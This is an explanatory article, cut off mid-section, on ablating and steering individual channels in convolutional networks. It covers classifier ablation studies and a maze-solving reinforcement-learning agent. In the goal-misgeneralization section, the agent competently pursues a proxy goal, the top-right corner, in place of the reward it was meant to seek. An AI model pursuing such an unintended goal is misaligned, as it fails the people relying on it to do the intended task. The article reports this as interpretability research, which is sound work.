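# Ablating and steering single channels in convolutional networks

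## What a channel is and how one is changed during a forward pass

A convolutional neural network is a neural network used mainly to process images. It takes in a picture as a grid of pixel values and passes it through a series of layers, each of which computes new grids of numbers from the grids before it. Each of these new grids is a channel (older papers also call it a feature map or a unit), and each number in it is an activation. To find out what a channel does, researchers change its activations during a forward pass, which is one run of the network from input to output, and observe how the output changes. This is called an intervention, and it leaves the input and the network's learned weights unchanged. Researchers call the intervention ablation when they want to remove the channel's contribution and steering when they want to push the output in a chosen direction.

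The same procedure works on networks that label photographs, generate images or play video games. It takes a few lines of code, but deciding what to insert and working out what the result means take much more work.

### Channels and positions

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across its input. At each position it multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath, sums the products and adds a constant called the bias. The result is one activation. For example, a three-by-three filter with −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle, +1 down the right and a bias of 0 turns a picture into a grid of activations that maps its vertical edges. If dark pixels are 0 and bright pixels are 1, the activation is 0 on an even patch because the products cancel. It is 3 where dark on the left meets bright on the right, and −3 where bright on the left meets dark on the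 right.

A colour picture comes as three grids, for red, green and blue, so a filter needs one slice of weights for each of them and sums over all three. Deeper layers work the same way with more grids. Writing X for the layer's input, W for its filters and b for the biases, the activation of channel c at row i and column j is

A[c, i, j] = b[c] + Σ W[c, k, p, q] · X[k, i + p, j + q]

where the sum runs over every input channel k and every row p and column q of the filter. A layer with C filters produces C channels, so its output is a block of C × H × W numbers (a tensor), H and W being the height and width of the grids.

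The weights in this formula depend on c but not on i or j, so the layer applies the same filter at every position. The channel index identifies the pattern an activation measures, and the position identifies where in the picture it is measured. If an object moves across the picture, the activations it causes move across the grid with it, apart from effects at the borders and some rounding where the network shrinks its grids. An experimenter can therefore write a large number at one position of a channel to give the later layers roughly what they would receive if the pattern were at that spot, even though the picture shows nothing there.

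Training sets the weights that determine which pattern each channel responds to, without anyone choosing the pattern. In a deep layer, that pattern may have no obvious name, so researchers need experiments to find out what the channel does.

### Editing a forward pass

An intervention on one activation goes like this:

1. Run the network on an input as far as the chosen layer, which gives the block A.
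2. Replace A[c, i, j] by a chosen value v.
3. Hand the altered block to the next layer and run the rest of the network as usual.
4. Compare the output with that of an unaltered run on the same input.

Common software libraries let a researcher attach a function to a layer. The function receives the layer's output and returns a substitute. Detaching the function restores the original network.

A game-playing agent makes one move per forward pass, so the experimenter normally repeats the edit at every step of a rollout (a full run through a level). If the network has no memory between steps, an edit at step 10 can affect step 11 only by changing where the agent ends up.

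Edits differ in how much of the block they cover. The counts below are for a layer of 128 channels, each 16 by 16, the size of the layer researchers have edited most in the maze agent described later.

| Scope of the edit | Activations changed |
| --- | --- |
| One position in one channel | 1 |
| A 4-by-4 region in one channel | 16 |
| One whole channel | 256 |
| The same 4-by-4 region in every channel | 2,048 |
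| The whole layer | 32,768 |

Two edits can raise a channel's overall level by similar amounts but differ in how much spatial information they preserve. Suppose that four neighbouring activations in a channel are 0, 0, 6, 0. Clamping the channel to 6, which means holding every activation at that value, gives 6, 6, 6, 6 and erases the information about where the pattern was. Adding an offset of 6 gives 6, 6, 12, 6, so the third position still stands out. An agent that steers by the location of the peak could behave normally after the offset but lose its way after the clamp.

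Ablation and steering use the same operation but differ in the choice of v. For ablation, the experimenter wants a value that carries no information about the input. Zero is the usual first choice, but it is a poor one for a channel whose value is normally around 5. For steering, the experimenter wants a value that should produce a particular behaviour, and it may lie well outside the channel's natural range, the values it takes on ordinary inputs. Steering can also add to the existing activations instead of overwriting them. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) used both methods in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They set a single activation to +5.5 to draw an agent towards a chosen place, and they also added or subtracted the difference between the activations from two versions of a maze.

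### Before or after the ReLU, and around the residual connection

Most networks apply a nonlinearity between convolutions, commonly the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Editing a channel just before a ReLU can have quite a different effect from editing it just after.

Setting an activation to −5, −50 or 0 before the ReLU has the same effect, because the next layer receives 0 in every case. An experimenter who tried a range of negative values there would get a flat line because of the ReLU, regardless of what the channel does. If the activation is set to −5 after the ReLU, the next convolution receives −5. No ordinary image could produce a negative value at that point, so the later layers would be processing a kind of input that never occurred in training.

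An offset also has different effects before and after the ReLU. If a channel's activations at four positions are −3, −1, 0 and 2 before the ReLU, the next layer normally receives 0, 0, 0 and 2. Adding 2 before the ReLU changes this to 0, 1, 2 and 4, while adding 2 after it gives 2, 2, 2 and 4. The earlier offset keeps the first three positions distinct when the ReLU would otherwise make them all zero, whereas the later one raises all four outputs equally.

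Many networks also contain residual connections. A residual block computes a function F(x) of its input x with a couple of convolutions, then outputs x + F(x). If a channel enters the block with the value 2 at some position and the convolutions contribute 0.5, the output is 2.5. Zeroing only the convolutions' contribution leaves the 2 in place and may have little effect on later layers. To remove the channel's whole value at that depth, an experimenter has to zero it after the addition.

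Mini and colleagues made their edits after a residual addition. The next residual block begins with a ReLU, so a negative value at the edited layer contributes nothing to that block's convolutions. But the skip connection also carries the value around the block to the next addition, whose output enters another convolution without passing through a ReLU. A negative value can therefore still affect the agent's move, though we cannot tell from the architecture alone whether the effect is large enough to notice.

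### Correlation and intervention

Much of what researchers know about individual channels began with collecting the inputs on which a channel is most active and seeing what they have in common. This method finds correlations, but a channel can correlate with something without the network using that correlation.

In a toy network, the last layer has two channels, and each has the value 4 on any photograph of a dog and 0 on every other photograph. The network computes its dog score as 1 times the first channel plus 0 times the second. Recorded activations can't distinguish the two channels, because both perfectly match the presence of a dog and the score. Changing one channel at a time shows that only the first affects the score. On a dog photograph, setting the first channel to 0 lowers the score from 4 to 0, while setting only the second to 0 leaves it at 4.

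Here we could have worked out the answer from the weights. In a real network, there may be ten layers between the channel and the output, each mixing hundreds of channels, so running the experiment is far easier than doing the algebra.

The test is less conclusive when the output doesn't change. If the score in the toy example were instead the larger of the two channels, both equal to 4, zeroing either one would leave the score at 4, but zeroing both would reduce it to 0. An unchanged output therefore shows only that the network didn't need the channel on that input with everything else intact, not that the network doesn't use it.

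The same question came up in practice with the maze agent. Mini and colleagues looked through the 128 channels of one layer and picked out eleven whose activations appeared to follow the position of a piece of cheese. So far they had only correlations, and any of these channels could have been like the toy's second channel, so they went on to edit them.

### The maze agent

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the agent that Mini and colleagues later analysed. They built on Procgen, a suite of simple arcade-style games that generates every level afresh so that an agent cannot succeed by memorising a few. In the maze game, a mouse has to reach a piece of cheese. The agent is a policy network that receives a picture of the maze and outputs a probability for each of five actions (moving in each of the four directions, and standing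 still). Langosco and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm, here Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), adjusts the weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. Reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode.

They trained fifteen of these networks. In each training maze for network n, the cheese was somewhere in the top-right n by n squares. Mini and colleagues focused on the n = 5 network, which was trained on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps.

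The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. It uses the IMPALA design, which researchers at DeepMind introduced in 2018, and stacks three identical IMPALA blocks. Each has one convolution, then a pooling step that halves the height and width of the grids, then two residual blocks of two convolutions each. The input picture is 64 by 64 pixels, so the grids are 32 by 32 after pooling in the first IMPALA block and 16 by 16 after pooling in the second. The edits that recur in the literature come after the first residual block of the second IMPALA block, about halfway through the network, where there are 128 channels of 16 by 16.

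The game runs on a grid of 25 by 25 squares, with padding around the smaller mazes. To convert a position in a channel into a place in the maze, Mini and colleagues scaled the channel's grid linearly to the maze's, so that each activation stands for a patch a little over one and a half squares wide. This mapping is a convention for locating the centre of the patch, and an activation can depend on a much larger area. The filters and pooling windows are all three by three, and counting back through the layers shows that an activation at the edited layer can depend on a region 45 pixels across, more than two thirds of the width of the picture. The network learned during training to track the cheese as sharply as it does in these channels, which the architecture allows but does not guarantee.

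### Goal misgeneralization

This agent attracted attention because, when the cheese is somewhere new, it often navigates competently to the top-right region of the maze, where the cheese used to be, and leaves the cheese uneaten. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent outside its training conditions keeps its skills but earns little reward, and acts as though it were maximising some other reward. They contrast it with an ordinary failure of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or flails about.

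Their formal definition turns on what it means to act "as though". Take a trajectory τ, the record of what an agent did. One can try to explain τ by supposing that the agent was pursuing some reward function R, and average over the candidate reward functions, weighting each by its prior probability:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R)

Alternatively, we can suppose that a fixed mechanism d with no goal produced τ, and average over such mechanisms in the same way to get p_dev(τ). A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agt(τ) is on average greater than p_dev(τ), so that pursuing a goal explains the behaviour better than a fixed mechanism does. Langosco and colleagues could calculate these quantities only in a small gridworld. For the Procgen games, they watched the agent and proposed a plausible substitute goal, such as "go to the upper right corner", and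 they acknowledge that other substitutes might fit as well.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which uses its own rebuilt version of the task, notes that Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, suggested a maze of this kind in 2019. The problem is that "reach the cheese" and "reach the corner" earn the same reward, or nearly the same, during training. More varied training helps, though how quickly depends on the game. In CoinRun, a side-scrolling game where the coin normally sits at the right-hand end of the level, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In the maze, Langosco and colleagues widened the region where the cheese could appear and found that the agents kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large.

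Mini and colleagues ran the n = 5 agent in mazes where the cheese lay outside the top-right five by five squares and the route to the cheese forked from the route to the corner. The agent reached the cheese in about 71% of them. A regression on three distances (from the cheese to the corner in a straight line, and from the fork to the cheese both in a straight line and along the path) predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time, against 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The straight-line distance from fork to cheese mattered even after allowing for the length of the path, which is odd because the agent's reward depended only on reaching the cheese. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has at least two goals and that features of the maze affect which one it pursues. This makes the agent convenient for testing channels, because its behaviour is already finely balanced between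 two destinations and an edit that affects one of them has a good chance of changing where it goes.

Other maze agents have behaved similarly. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, examined a network that had learned to identify walls and pathways and also tended to move to the top-right corner. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, compared convolutional agents with many different training histories. They trained each agent to reach an object of one colour and shape, trained many of them again with a different object, and then offered each agent 276 different pairs of objects. For 108 of these agents, they gave each object one score per agent, and the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Preferences from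 the first stage of training often survived the second.

Brown and Young also found that shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Langosco and colleagues had seen the reverse. Their agent, which had learned to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. But that was one pair of objects, and Brown and Young trained on twelve different ones, so their result is the safer guide to the general tendency. Neither group looked inside the networks, so their experiments don't show which activations are responsible for the agents' choices.

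### The Heist agent

The maze game has one object to reach. Heist, another Procgen game, has up to four: a blue, a green and a red key, each of which opens a lock of its own colour, and a gem behind the locks. In a full level, the agent must collect the keys in that order before it can reach the gem. A master's student at the University of Cape Town trained an agent on Heist to study how a network with several targets represents which one comes next.

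The Heist agent is much smaller than the maze agent, with 5 convolutional layers instead of 15, followed by fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input and the grid structure disappears. The smaller design comes from *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which used it to study an agent playing CoinRun. Having fewer layers leaves fewer places to search, but it also made training harder. The full IMPALA network can learn Heist from a limited set of levels, whereas the small one converged only with an unlimited supply of new ones. It trained with PPO for about 800 million steps and reached an average reward of 9.99 out of 10. Most of the experiments use one of the 60 snapshots saved during training, and particular channels behave somewhat differently from one snapshot to another.

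Training also left this agent with a habit of going to the blue key first. It does so about 93% of the time in a cross-shaped maze where each arm holds one object and no locks block the gem.

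## Zeroing one channel at a time in image classifiers

An agent is awkward to test, because one altered move changes everything that follows. An image classifier gives one answer per picture, and the answer is right or wrong, so researchers can simply count the damage an ablation does. The usual experiment goes like this:

1. Run the trained network on test pictures that it did not see in training, and record its accuracy overall and on each class.
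2. Set every activation of one channel to zero, whatever the picture, and run the test set again.
3. Record how far the overall accuracy and the accuracy on each class have fallen.
4. Restore the channel and move on to the next one.

The network is not retrained after a channel is zeroed, so it cannot adapt to the missing channel. Zeroing each channel of a 512-channel layer in turn and testing on 36,500 pictures takes about 19 million runs, although the layers before the edit have to run only once per picture. The next section covers whether zero is a good replacement value.

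Accuracy figures for single classes are coarse. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has 50 validation pictures per class, so each picture accounts for two percentage points of its class's accuracy.

### Class selectivity

A natural guess is that the channels that matter most are those that respond to one class and ignore the rest. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, tested this guess with a measure borrowed from neuroscience. For each class, they averaged a channel's activation over all positions and all test pictures of that class. If μ_max is the highest of these class averages and μ_−max is the channel's average over all the other classes, then

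selectivity = (μ_max − μ_−max) / (μ_max + μ_−max)

Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so selectivity lies between 0 and 1. A channel with the same average on every class scores 0, and one that is active on a single class scores 1. If a channel averages 3 on school buses and 1 on everything else, its selectivity is (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5.

A channel that averages 0.03 on school buses and 0.01 on everything else also scores 0.5, although it passes on a hundred times less to the next layer. The measure also undervalues channels that carry information about many classes. For example, a channel that averages 2 on half of 1,000 classes and 0 on the other half separates the two halves perfectly, but its selectivity is only about 0.33. Morcos and colleagues knew about this second problem and repeated their tests with mutual information, which counts information about any number of classes.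 They got much the same results.

### Memorising and generalising

Morcos and colleagues used three networks: a small fully connected one trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), and ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, trained on ImageNet. They zeroed channels one at a time, and also zeroed increasing numbers of them in random order and plotted accuracy against the number removed. The curve starts at the network's normal accuracy and ends at chance. In the two convolutional networks, they removed channels only from the last three layers.

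They wanted to know whether networks that memorise their training data depend more on individual channels than networks that find real patterns in it. They forced memorisation by shuffling some or all of the training labels, so a picture of a frog might be labelled "truck". A network can fit shuffled labels only by memorising the label of each picture. It can't do well on new pictures, so they measured accuracy on the training set for this comparison.

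Accuracy fell faster in the networks trained on shuffled labels, though shuffling a larger fraction of the labels did not always make it fall faster. Morcos and colleagues suggest that memorising takes up more of a network's capacity, which makes a randomly chosen channel more likely to be in use.

Shuffled labels are an extreme case, so Morcos and colleagues also trained 200 networks of one design on the ordinary CIFAR-10 labels, varying only the starting weights, the order of the data and the learning rate. The five networks that did best on new pictures withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. In another 192 networks with varied training settings, the area under the ablation curve had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy, where 1 means the two orderings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. Ablation might therefore help estimate how well a network generalises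 without a test set, but the evidence comes from small pictures in ten classes, and the team calls for trials on harder data.

They then compared each channel's selectivity with the rise in test loss from zeroing that channel alone. Test loss is an error score that takes the network's confidence into account. The rank correlation was 0.095 on MNIST and −0.428 on CIFAR-10, where zeroing more selective channels tended to raise the loss less. In the ImageNet network, zeroing a selective channel also did no more harm than zeroing an unselective one.

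In the CIFAR-10 networks, selectivity rises with depth while the damage from zeroing a channel falls, so pooling the layers would give a negative correlation even if selectivity made no difference within any layer. When Morcos and colleagues checked each layer separately, most of the negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later ones showed no relationship. They concluded that selectivity is a poor guide to importance, that highly selective channels may even be harmful, and that studying a network through such channels may mislead. They measured selectivity only for classes, and left open whether their conclusion extends to channels that are selective for features such as fur or wheels.

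### Small losses overall, large losses on a few classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, ran a similar experiment but also looked at each class separately. They trained both AlexNet and ResNet-18 on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene.

One channel in the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet trained on Places responds to beds. Zeroing it lowered accuracy over all the scene classes only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Another channel responds to waterfalls. Zeroing it lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points and also reduced accuracy on fountains and hot springs.

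When every class has the same number of test pictures, the overall drop in accuracy is the average of the class drops. If zeroing a channel lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points on one class of 1,000 and leaves the other 999 unchanged, overall accuracy falls by 30 / 1,000 = 0.03 points. On ImageNet, that is 15 more pictures wrong out of 50,000. A second channel whose removal lowers accuracy by 0.1 points on every class would look more than three times as important, even though no class would be noticeably affected. For the bed channel, drops of 23 and 15 points on two classes, averaged over 365 classes, come to about 0.1 points, roughly half the overall loss. Slight gains on other classes can shrink the overall drop further, and Zhou and colleagues saw such gains, with no obvious pattern.

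The two papers' results agree, since Zhou and colleagues also found that zeroing more selective channels did less damage to overall accuracy. It did more damage, however, to accuracy on the worst-hit class. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, more than half the channels, when zeroed individually, lowered accuracy on at least one scene class by over 10 points, while none lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point. Whether a selective channel looks important therefore depends on which average one takes, and the overall average is a bad choice for finding specialized channels.

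The worst of 365 classes is bound to show some loss by chance, but a 10-point loss on Places means 20 pictures out of 200, and the classes that suffered most generally matched what the channel responded to. Zhou and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on channels from three copies of AlexNet to predict which class a channel's removal would hurt most, then tested it on two other copies. Given the channel's selectivity for each class, it was right about 38% of the time, compared with 0.3% for a blind guess.

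They then removed several channels for the same class, at each step choosing the one whose removal reduced performance on that class most. Removing five reduced it by about 28 points on average and removing ten by more than 40, while removing channels at random made almost no difference. These figures are probably a little high, because they chose the channels and measured the drop on the same validation images.

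How a network was trained also affects what such tests find. Dropout zeroes random activations or channels at each training step, so it is itself a kind of ablation, and a network trained with it has already been trained to work with some of them missing. When Zhou and colleagues dropped half the channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer at each training step, zeroing any one of them afterwards did far less damage to the worst-hit class. The layer before became more vulnerable, as if the specialisation had moved back one layer. Batch normalisation, which rescales each channel's activations to a standard average and spread during training, also made single channels less critical to particular classes. Morcos and colleagues likewise found that it made networks more robust to ablation and their channels less selective. A channel in one network may therefore look dispensable while a similar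 channel in another looks vital because the two networks were trained differently.

### Matching channels to objects

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) set out to establish both what a channel responds to and which classes lose accuracy when it is removed. A large accuracy drop on ski resorts, for example, is easier to understand if the removed channel responds to snow. They studied VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on Places, and concentrated on the 512 channels of its last convolutional layer.

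To label a channel, they enlarged its grid of activations to the size of the picture and marked the positions where the activation was in the top 1% of the channel's values across the whole dataset. A separate network, trained to outline objects, marked where each of 1,825 concepts appeared in the same pictures. They compared the two sets of marks by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area with both marks divided by the area with at least one. If the channel's marks cover 100 pixels, the snow marks cover 150, and 50 pixels have both, the IoU is 50 / 200 = 0.25. They labeled each channel with the concept that had the highest IoU.

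Bau and colleagues counted an IoU above 4% as a match. This is stricter than it sounds, because the channel's marks cover only 1% of the dataset's area, so its IoU with a concept that covers 5% could never exceed 20%. By this standard, channels in the last layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts of objects, 12 materials and 8 colours. One channel matched airplanes with an IoU of 9%, although Places has no airplane label. A simple threshold on this channel's peak activation alone picked out the airliners and warplanes in ImageNet with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

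They zeroed each channel in turn and ranked the channels by how much this hurt recognition of a given scene. The four channels that mattered most for recognizing ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The ranking used training pictures, while the effect of zeroing whole groups of channels was measured on validation pictures, which avoids the overlap in Zhou and colleagues' experiment.

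| Channels zeroed in the last convolutional layer | Ski resort against all other scenes | All 365 classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important for ski resorts | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| Guessing | 50% | 0.27% |

The middle column gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of ski resorts that the network recognises and the share of other scenes that it correctly rejects. If the intact network almost never mistakes another scene for a ski resort, its balanced accuracy of 81.4% means that it recognises about 63% of ski resorts. On the same assumption, it recognises about 28% after losing four channels and 7% after losing twenty. Ski resorts are typical in this respect. Across all 365 classes, removing the 20 most important channels for a class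 lowered balanced accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

Bau and colleagues also found that the channels that matched concepts most closely tended to be important to many classes rather than one. A snow channel, for example, can help with any snowy scene, so its class selectivity would be modest even though a person could easily say what it does. This is another reason to doubt that class selectivity identifies the channels worth studying.

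Balanced accuracy matters because a damaged network can score well on a single class. Zhao and Zhang (2021), in *Quantitative Effectiveness Assessment and Role Categorization of Individual Units*, ranked the 512 channels in the same layer of a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet by their importance for one class, the hognose snake, which they judged by how orderly the channels' activation patterns were. They then zeroed channels from the least important upwards and measured accuracy on snake pictures alone. Accuracy rose from 58% to 92% with 96% of the channels zeroed, then dropped to zero within 17 more removals. The rise could mean that most of the layer had been interfering with recognition of the snake, or that the damaged network had become biased towards answering "hognose snake". A network that gave that answer to every picture would score 100% on this test. Testing on pictures of other classes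 would show which explanation is right.

### Whether networks need selective channels

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, argue that ablating a trained network, as in all the work described so far, can't show whether it needed selective channels to learn the task. Its later layers learned their weights with the channel present, so zeroing the channel tests how well the network performs after suddenly losing it, not whether it could have learned the task another way. Redundancy can also hide a property that matters, as in the earlier toy example where either of two channels could replace the other.

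Their alternative was to control selectivity during training. The formula for selectivity is differentiable, meaning that training can adjust the weights to raise or lower it, so they added it to the loss that the network minimises:

loss = classification error − α · S

Here S is the channels' selectivity, averaged within each layer and then across layers. A negative α penalises selectivity, a positive α rewards it, and zero gives ordinary training. They trained 20 networks at each setting.

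In ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, setting α to −1 to penalise selectivity reduced its average from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. Accuracy was back to about its original level when selectivity was reduced to 0.12, and fell below that level only when selectivity dropped below about 0.10. The penalty did not improve the accuracy of ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, but it could reduce selectivity by 60% without lowering accuracy, and removing nearly all selectivity lowered accuracy by about two points. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy even at the smallest setting tested. The researchers also checked that the penalty hadn't just moved the same selectivity from single channels into combinations of channels.

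This is strong evidence that a network can classify pictures well with little class selectivity. I don't think it weakens the case for the bed channel, though, because a network that has learned to recognise bedrooms without a bed channel is different from the one Zhou and colleagues tested, which had such a channel and used it. Their experiment tested what a particular network relies on, while the evidence here concerns what any network of that design must have.

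In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) tracked ResNet-50 through its training on ImageNet to find out why ordinary training produces so many selective channels if they are unnecessary. Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch (one pass through the training pictures). Over the next few epochs it fell in the early and middle parts of the network but stayed high in the last part. Heavily penalizing selectivity in the early and middle parts from the start of training, and keeping the penalty in place, did lasting damage to accuracy. Applying the same penalty from the second epoch onwards had little effect. They infer that the selective channels in the early and middle parts of a finished network are mostly left over from a brief period when the network needed them, though it is unclear why it needs them then.

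Ranadive and colleagues also zeroed channels in the trained networks, comparing removal of the most selective first with removal in random order. Random removal did more harm in the early and middle parts of the network, but removing the most selective channels first did more harm in the last part. This helps to reconcile the earlier results, since Bau and colleagues' ski resort experiment and Zhou and colleagues' bed channel both concern the last convolutional layer. It does not fully agree with Morcos and colleagues, who found no relationship in the later layers between a channel's selectivity and the harm from removing it, but they removed one channel at a time, while Ranadive and colleagues removed many.

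### Better ways to pick the channels that matter

Morcos and colleagues' measure of selectivity does not depend on how strongly a channel fires, and zeroing a channel that is always close to zero can't make much difference. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) considered both selectivity and average activity. They plotted each unit in a layer by how much more active it was on a given class than on others (a plain difference, without the division in Morcos and colleagues' formula) and by how active it was on average. They divided the plot into a four-by-four grid with the same number of units in each cell, zeroed the units in one cell at a time, and recorded how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of classes.

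Hayne and colleagues did this for AlexNet, VGG-16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet-101, trained on ImageNet. In each network, zeroing the cell with the most selective and most active units did the most damage. Zeroing most other cells had little effect in AlexNet and VGG-16, but the damage was more spread out in the other two networks. The size of the effect varied a good deal by class. Zeroing the top cell in AlexNet's third convolutional layer lowered the rank of "bookcase" by nearly 300 places, but zeroing any one cell in any layer never lowered the rank of the junco, a small bird, by more than 60. They think earlier studies found only a weak link between selectivity and damage because those studies mixed strongly active selective units with weakly active ones. Their evidence covers 50 classes in AlexNet and only eight in each of the other networks. It also concerns groups of units, so zeroing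 a single channel from the top cell might still have little effect.

They compared the damage from zeroing each unit with how well a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's activations, could predict the class from that unit. Probes did well both on units that favoured the class and on units that favoured everything except the class, but zeroing the latter had no effect on the network's recognition of the class. Those units seem to hold information about the class that the network doesn't use. Another explanation is that they are relatively quiet on pictures of the class, so zeroing them there changes little. They may still help the network avoid wrongly giving that class as its answer for other pictures, which the test didn't measure.

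A more direct approach is to estimate how much each channel adds to the network's answer and remove the channels that add most. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) did this for ResNet-50 on ImageNet in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*. They used integrated gradients, which divides the network's top score among the channels. A highly active channel can have a negative share, meaning that it lowers the score, which its activations alone would not reveal. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrote the shares as combinations of a few recurring patterns, to find groups of channels that contribute together.

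Zeroing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two patterns most closely tied to the class "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Keeping only the chosen channels gave a network that could recognise black widows and little else. Melander and colleagues repeated the test on all 1,000 classes and found that zeroing channels chosen by contribution did more targeted damage than zeroing channels chosen by activation, so fewer channels had to be zeroed. They found the patterns in ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures and drew their test pictures from the same set, so the exact size of the effect on new pictures is unknown. The comparison between the two selection methods is more reliable, because both had the advantage of being tested on pictures from that set.

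The result fits with the work from 2018 and 2020, which found that a small set of channels carries most of the recognition of a given class and that zeroing the set has little effect on other classes. The method for finding the set has since improved. Shu (2026), in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, chose channels by where in the picture their information lies, and found that ablating channels concentrated on a part of the object affected the predicted class more. Shu also projected single deep channels back into picture form and found that each retained much of the whole scene, including the background. The object stood out only after the channels were added up with their positive and negative weights, because much of the shared background cancelled. If that is right, some channels matter because they cancel background,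 and a search for channels that look like the object would miss them.

*Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) takes Morcos and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues as its points of reference but works at a finer scale. It ranks individual weights by size and tests how much accuracy each band of the ranking accounts for. Zhou and colleagues found that the total size of a channel's weights, unlike selectivity, predicted both the channel's overall importance and its importance to the worst-hit class.

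### Concept channels in CT scans

Nooralahzadeh, Bogensperger and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to medicine in *Sparse Concept Channels in Frozen 3D CT Vision Encoders*. They studied two networks that turn a CT scan into a list of numbers, PILLAR-0 for the chest and Merlin for the abdomen. For each medical finding, such as fluid around the lungs, they picked the ten numbers that best separated scans with the finding from scans without it. On PILLAR-0, a simple detector that used only those ten did as well as one that used all 1,152, with an average AUROC of 0.798 against 0.793. AUROC is the chance that a scan with the finding scores higher than one without it.

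They then set the ten numbers to zero and write in their abstract that the finding's score "collapses". AUROC fell by an average of 0.0060 for the finding, against 0.00003 for other findings, so the effect is specific but tiny. A detector that used only the ten zeroed numbers would have fallen to 0.5, so the detector in this test must also have used other numbers, which evidently held nearly all the same information. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that the ten numbers are necessary to detect a finding, although they are enough to do so.

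The result is also weak evidence about convolutional channels, because Nooralahzadeh and colleagues report the ablation only for PILLAR-0. That model's encoder is built on attention, which lets each patch of the scan draw on information from other patches. According to *Enhancing Fine-Grained Spatial Grounding in 3D CT Report Generation via Discriminative Guidance* (2026), it uses convolution only in the first step, to cut the scan into patches. Each "channel" in the study is a single number in the encoder's final output, rather than a grid of values at different positions. Merlin's encoder is convolutional, as *Resolution Meets Reduction* (2026) notes, and *ORACLE-CT* (2026) places it in a family of three-dimensional residual networks. Zeroing whole channels inside Merlin would therefore be a closer counterpart to the ski resort experiment.

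## Choosing the value that replaces a removed activation

Removing an activation always means replacing it with another number, because the next layer needs a number to multiply by its weights. The result of an ablation therefore depends on both the original activation and its replacement. The classifier experiments described so far used zero, the easiest choice, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes in its study of language models that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for a network.

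### The algebra of a replacement

Suppose that an activation a affects the output through a single weight w, so that it contributes w · a, and that the edit leaves everything else unchanged. Replacing a by r changes the output by

w · r − w · a = w(r − a)

The mean of a over the test inputs is μ, and its variance, the average squared distance from that mean, is σ². We get the effect of each of three common replacements by averaging the change and its square over the inputs.

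| Replacement | Average change in the output | Average squared change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero (zero ablation) | −wμ | w²(σ² + μ²) |
| The mean μ (mean ablation) | 0 | w²σ² |
| The value from another input, picked at random (resample ablation) | 0 | 2w²σ² |

Zero ablation removes the variation in the activation a, which carries information about the input, and also shifts the output by −wμ on average, where μ is the mean of a, as a change to the next layer's bias would. Mean ablation only removes the variation. Resample ablation also leaves the average output unchanged, but its squared change is on average twice that of mean ablation because the inserted value varies as much as the one it replaces.

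Zeroing an activation and adding wμ, its outgoing weight times its mean, to the next layer's bias is equivalent to mean ablation. *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks* (Berisha, Mehnert and Condurache, 2025) uses this to shrink image classifiers. The method deletes the units that vary least and folds their means into the next layer's bias. In the transformer DeiT-Base, deleting 20% of the hidden units in the fully connected blocks lowered ImageNet accuracy from 81.73% to 80.87% before any retraining. A small drop is expected, since the mean squared error from replacing an activation with its mean equals its variance, which is lowest for the deleted units.

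### A channel that never reaches zero

The shift can be much larger than the effect that the experimenter wants to measure. In the maze agent's last convolutional layer, each channel is an 8-by-8 grid that feeds into a fully connected layer. The 64 activations of channel 7 in this layer add up to between about 20 and 55, depending on the maze and the mouse's position. (One of the eleven cheese-tracking channels is also number 7, but it belongs to the layer halfway through the network.)

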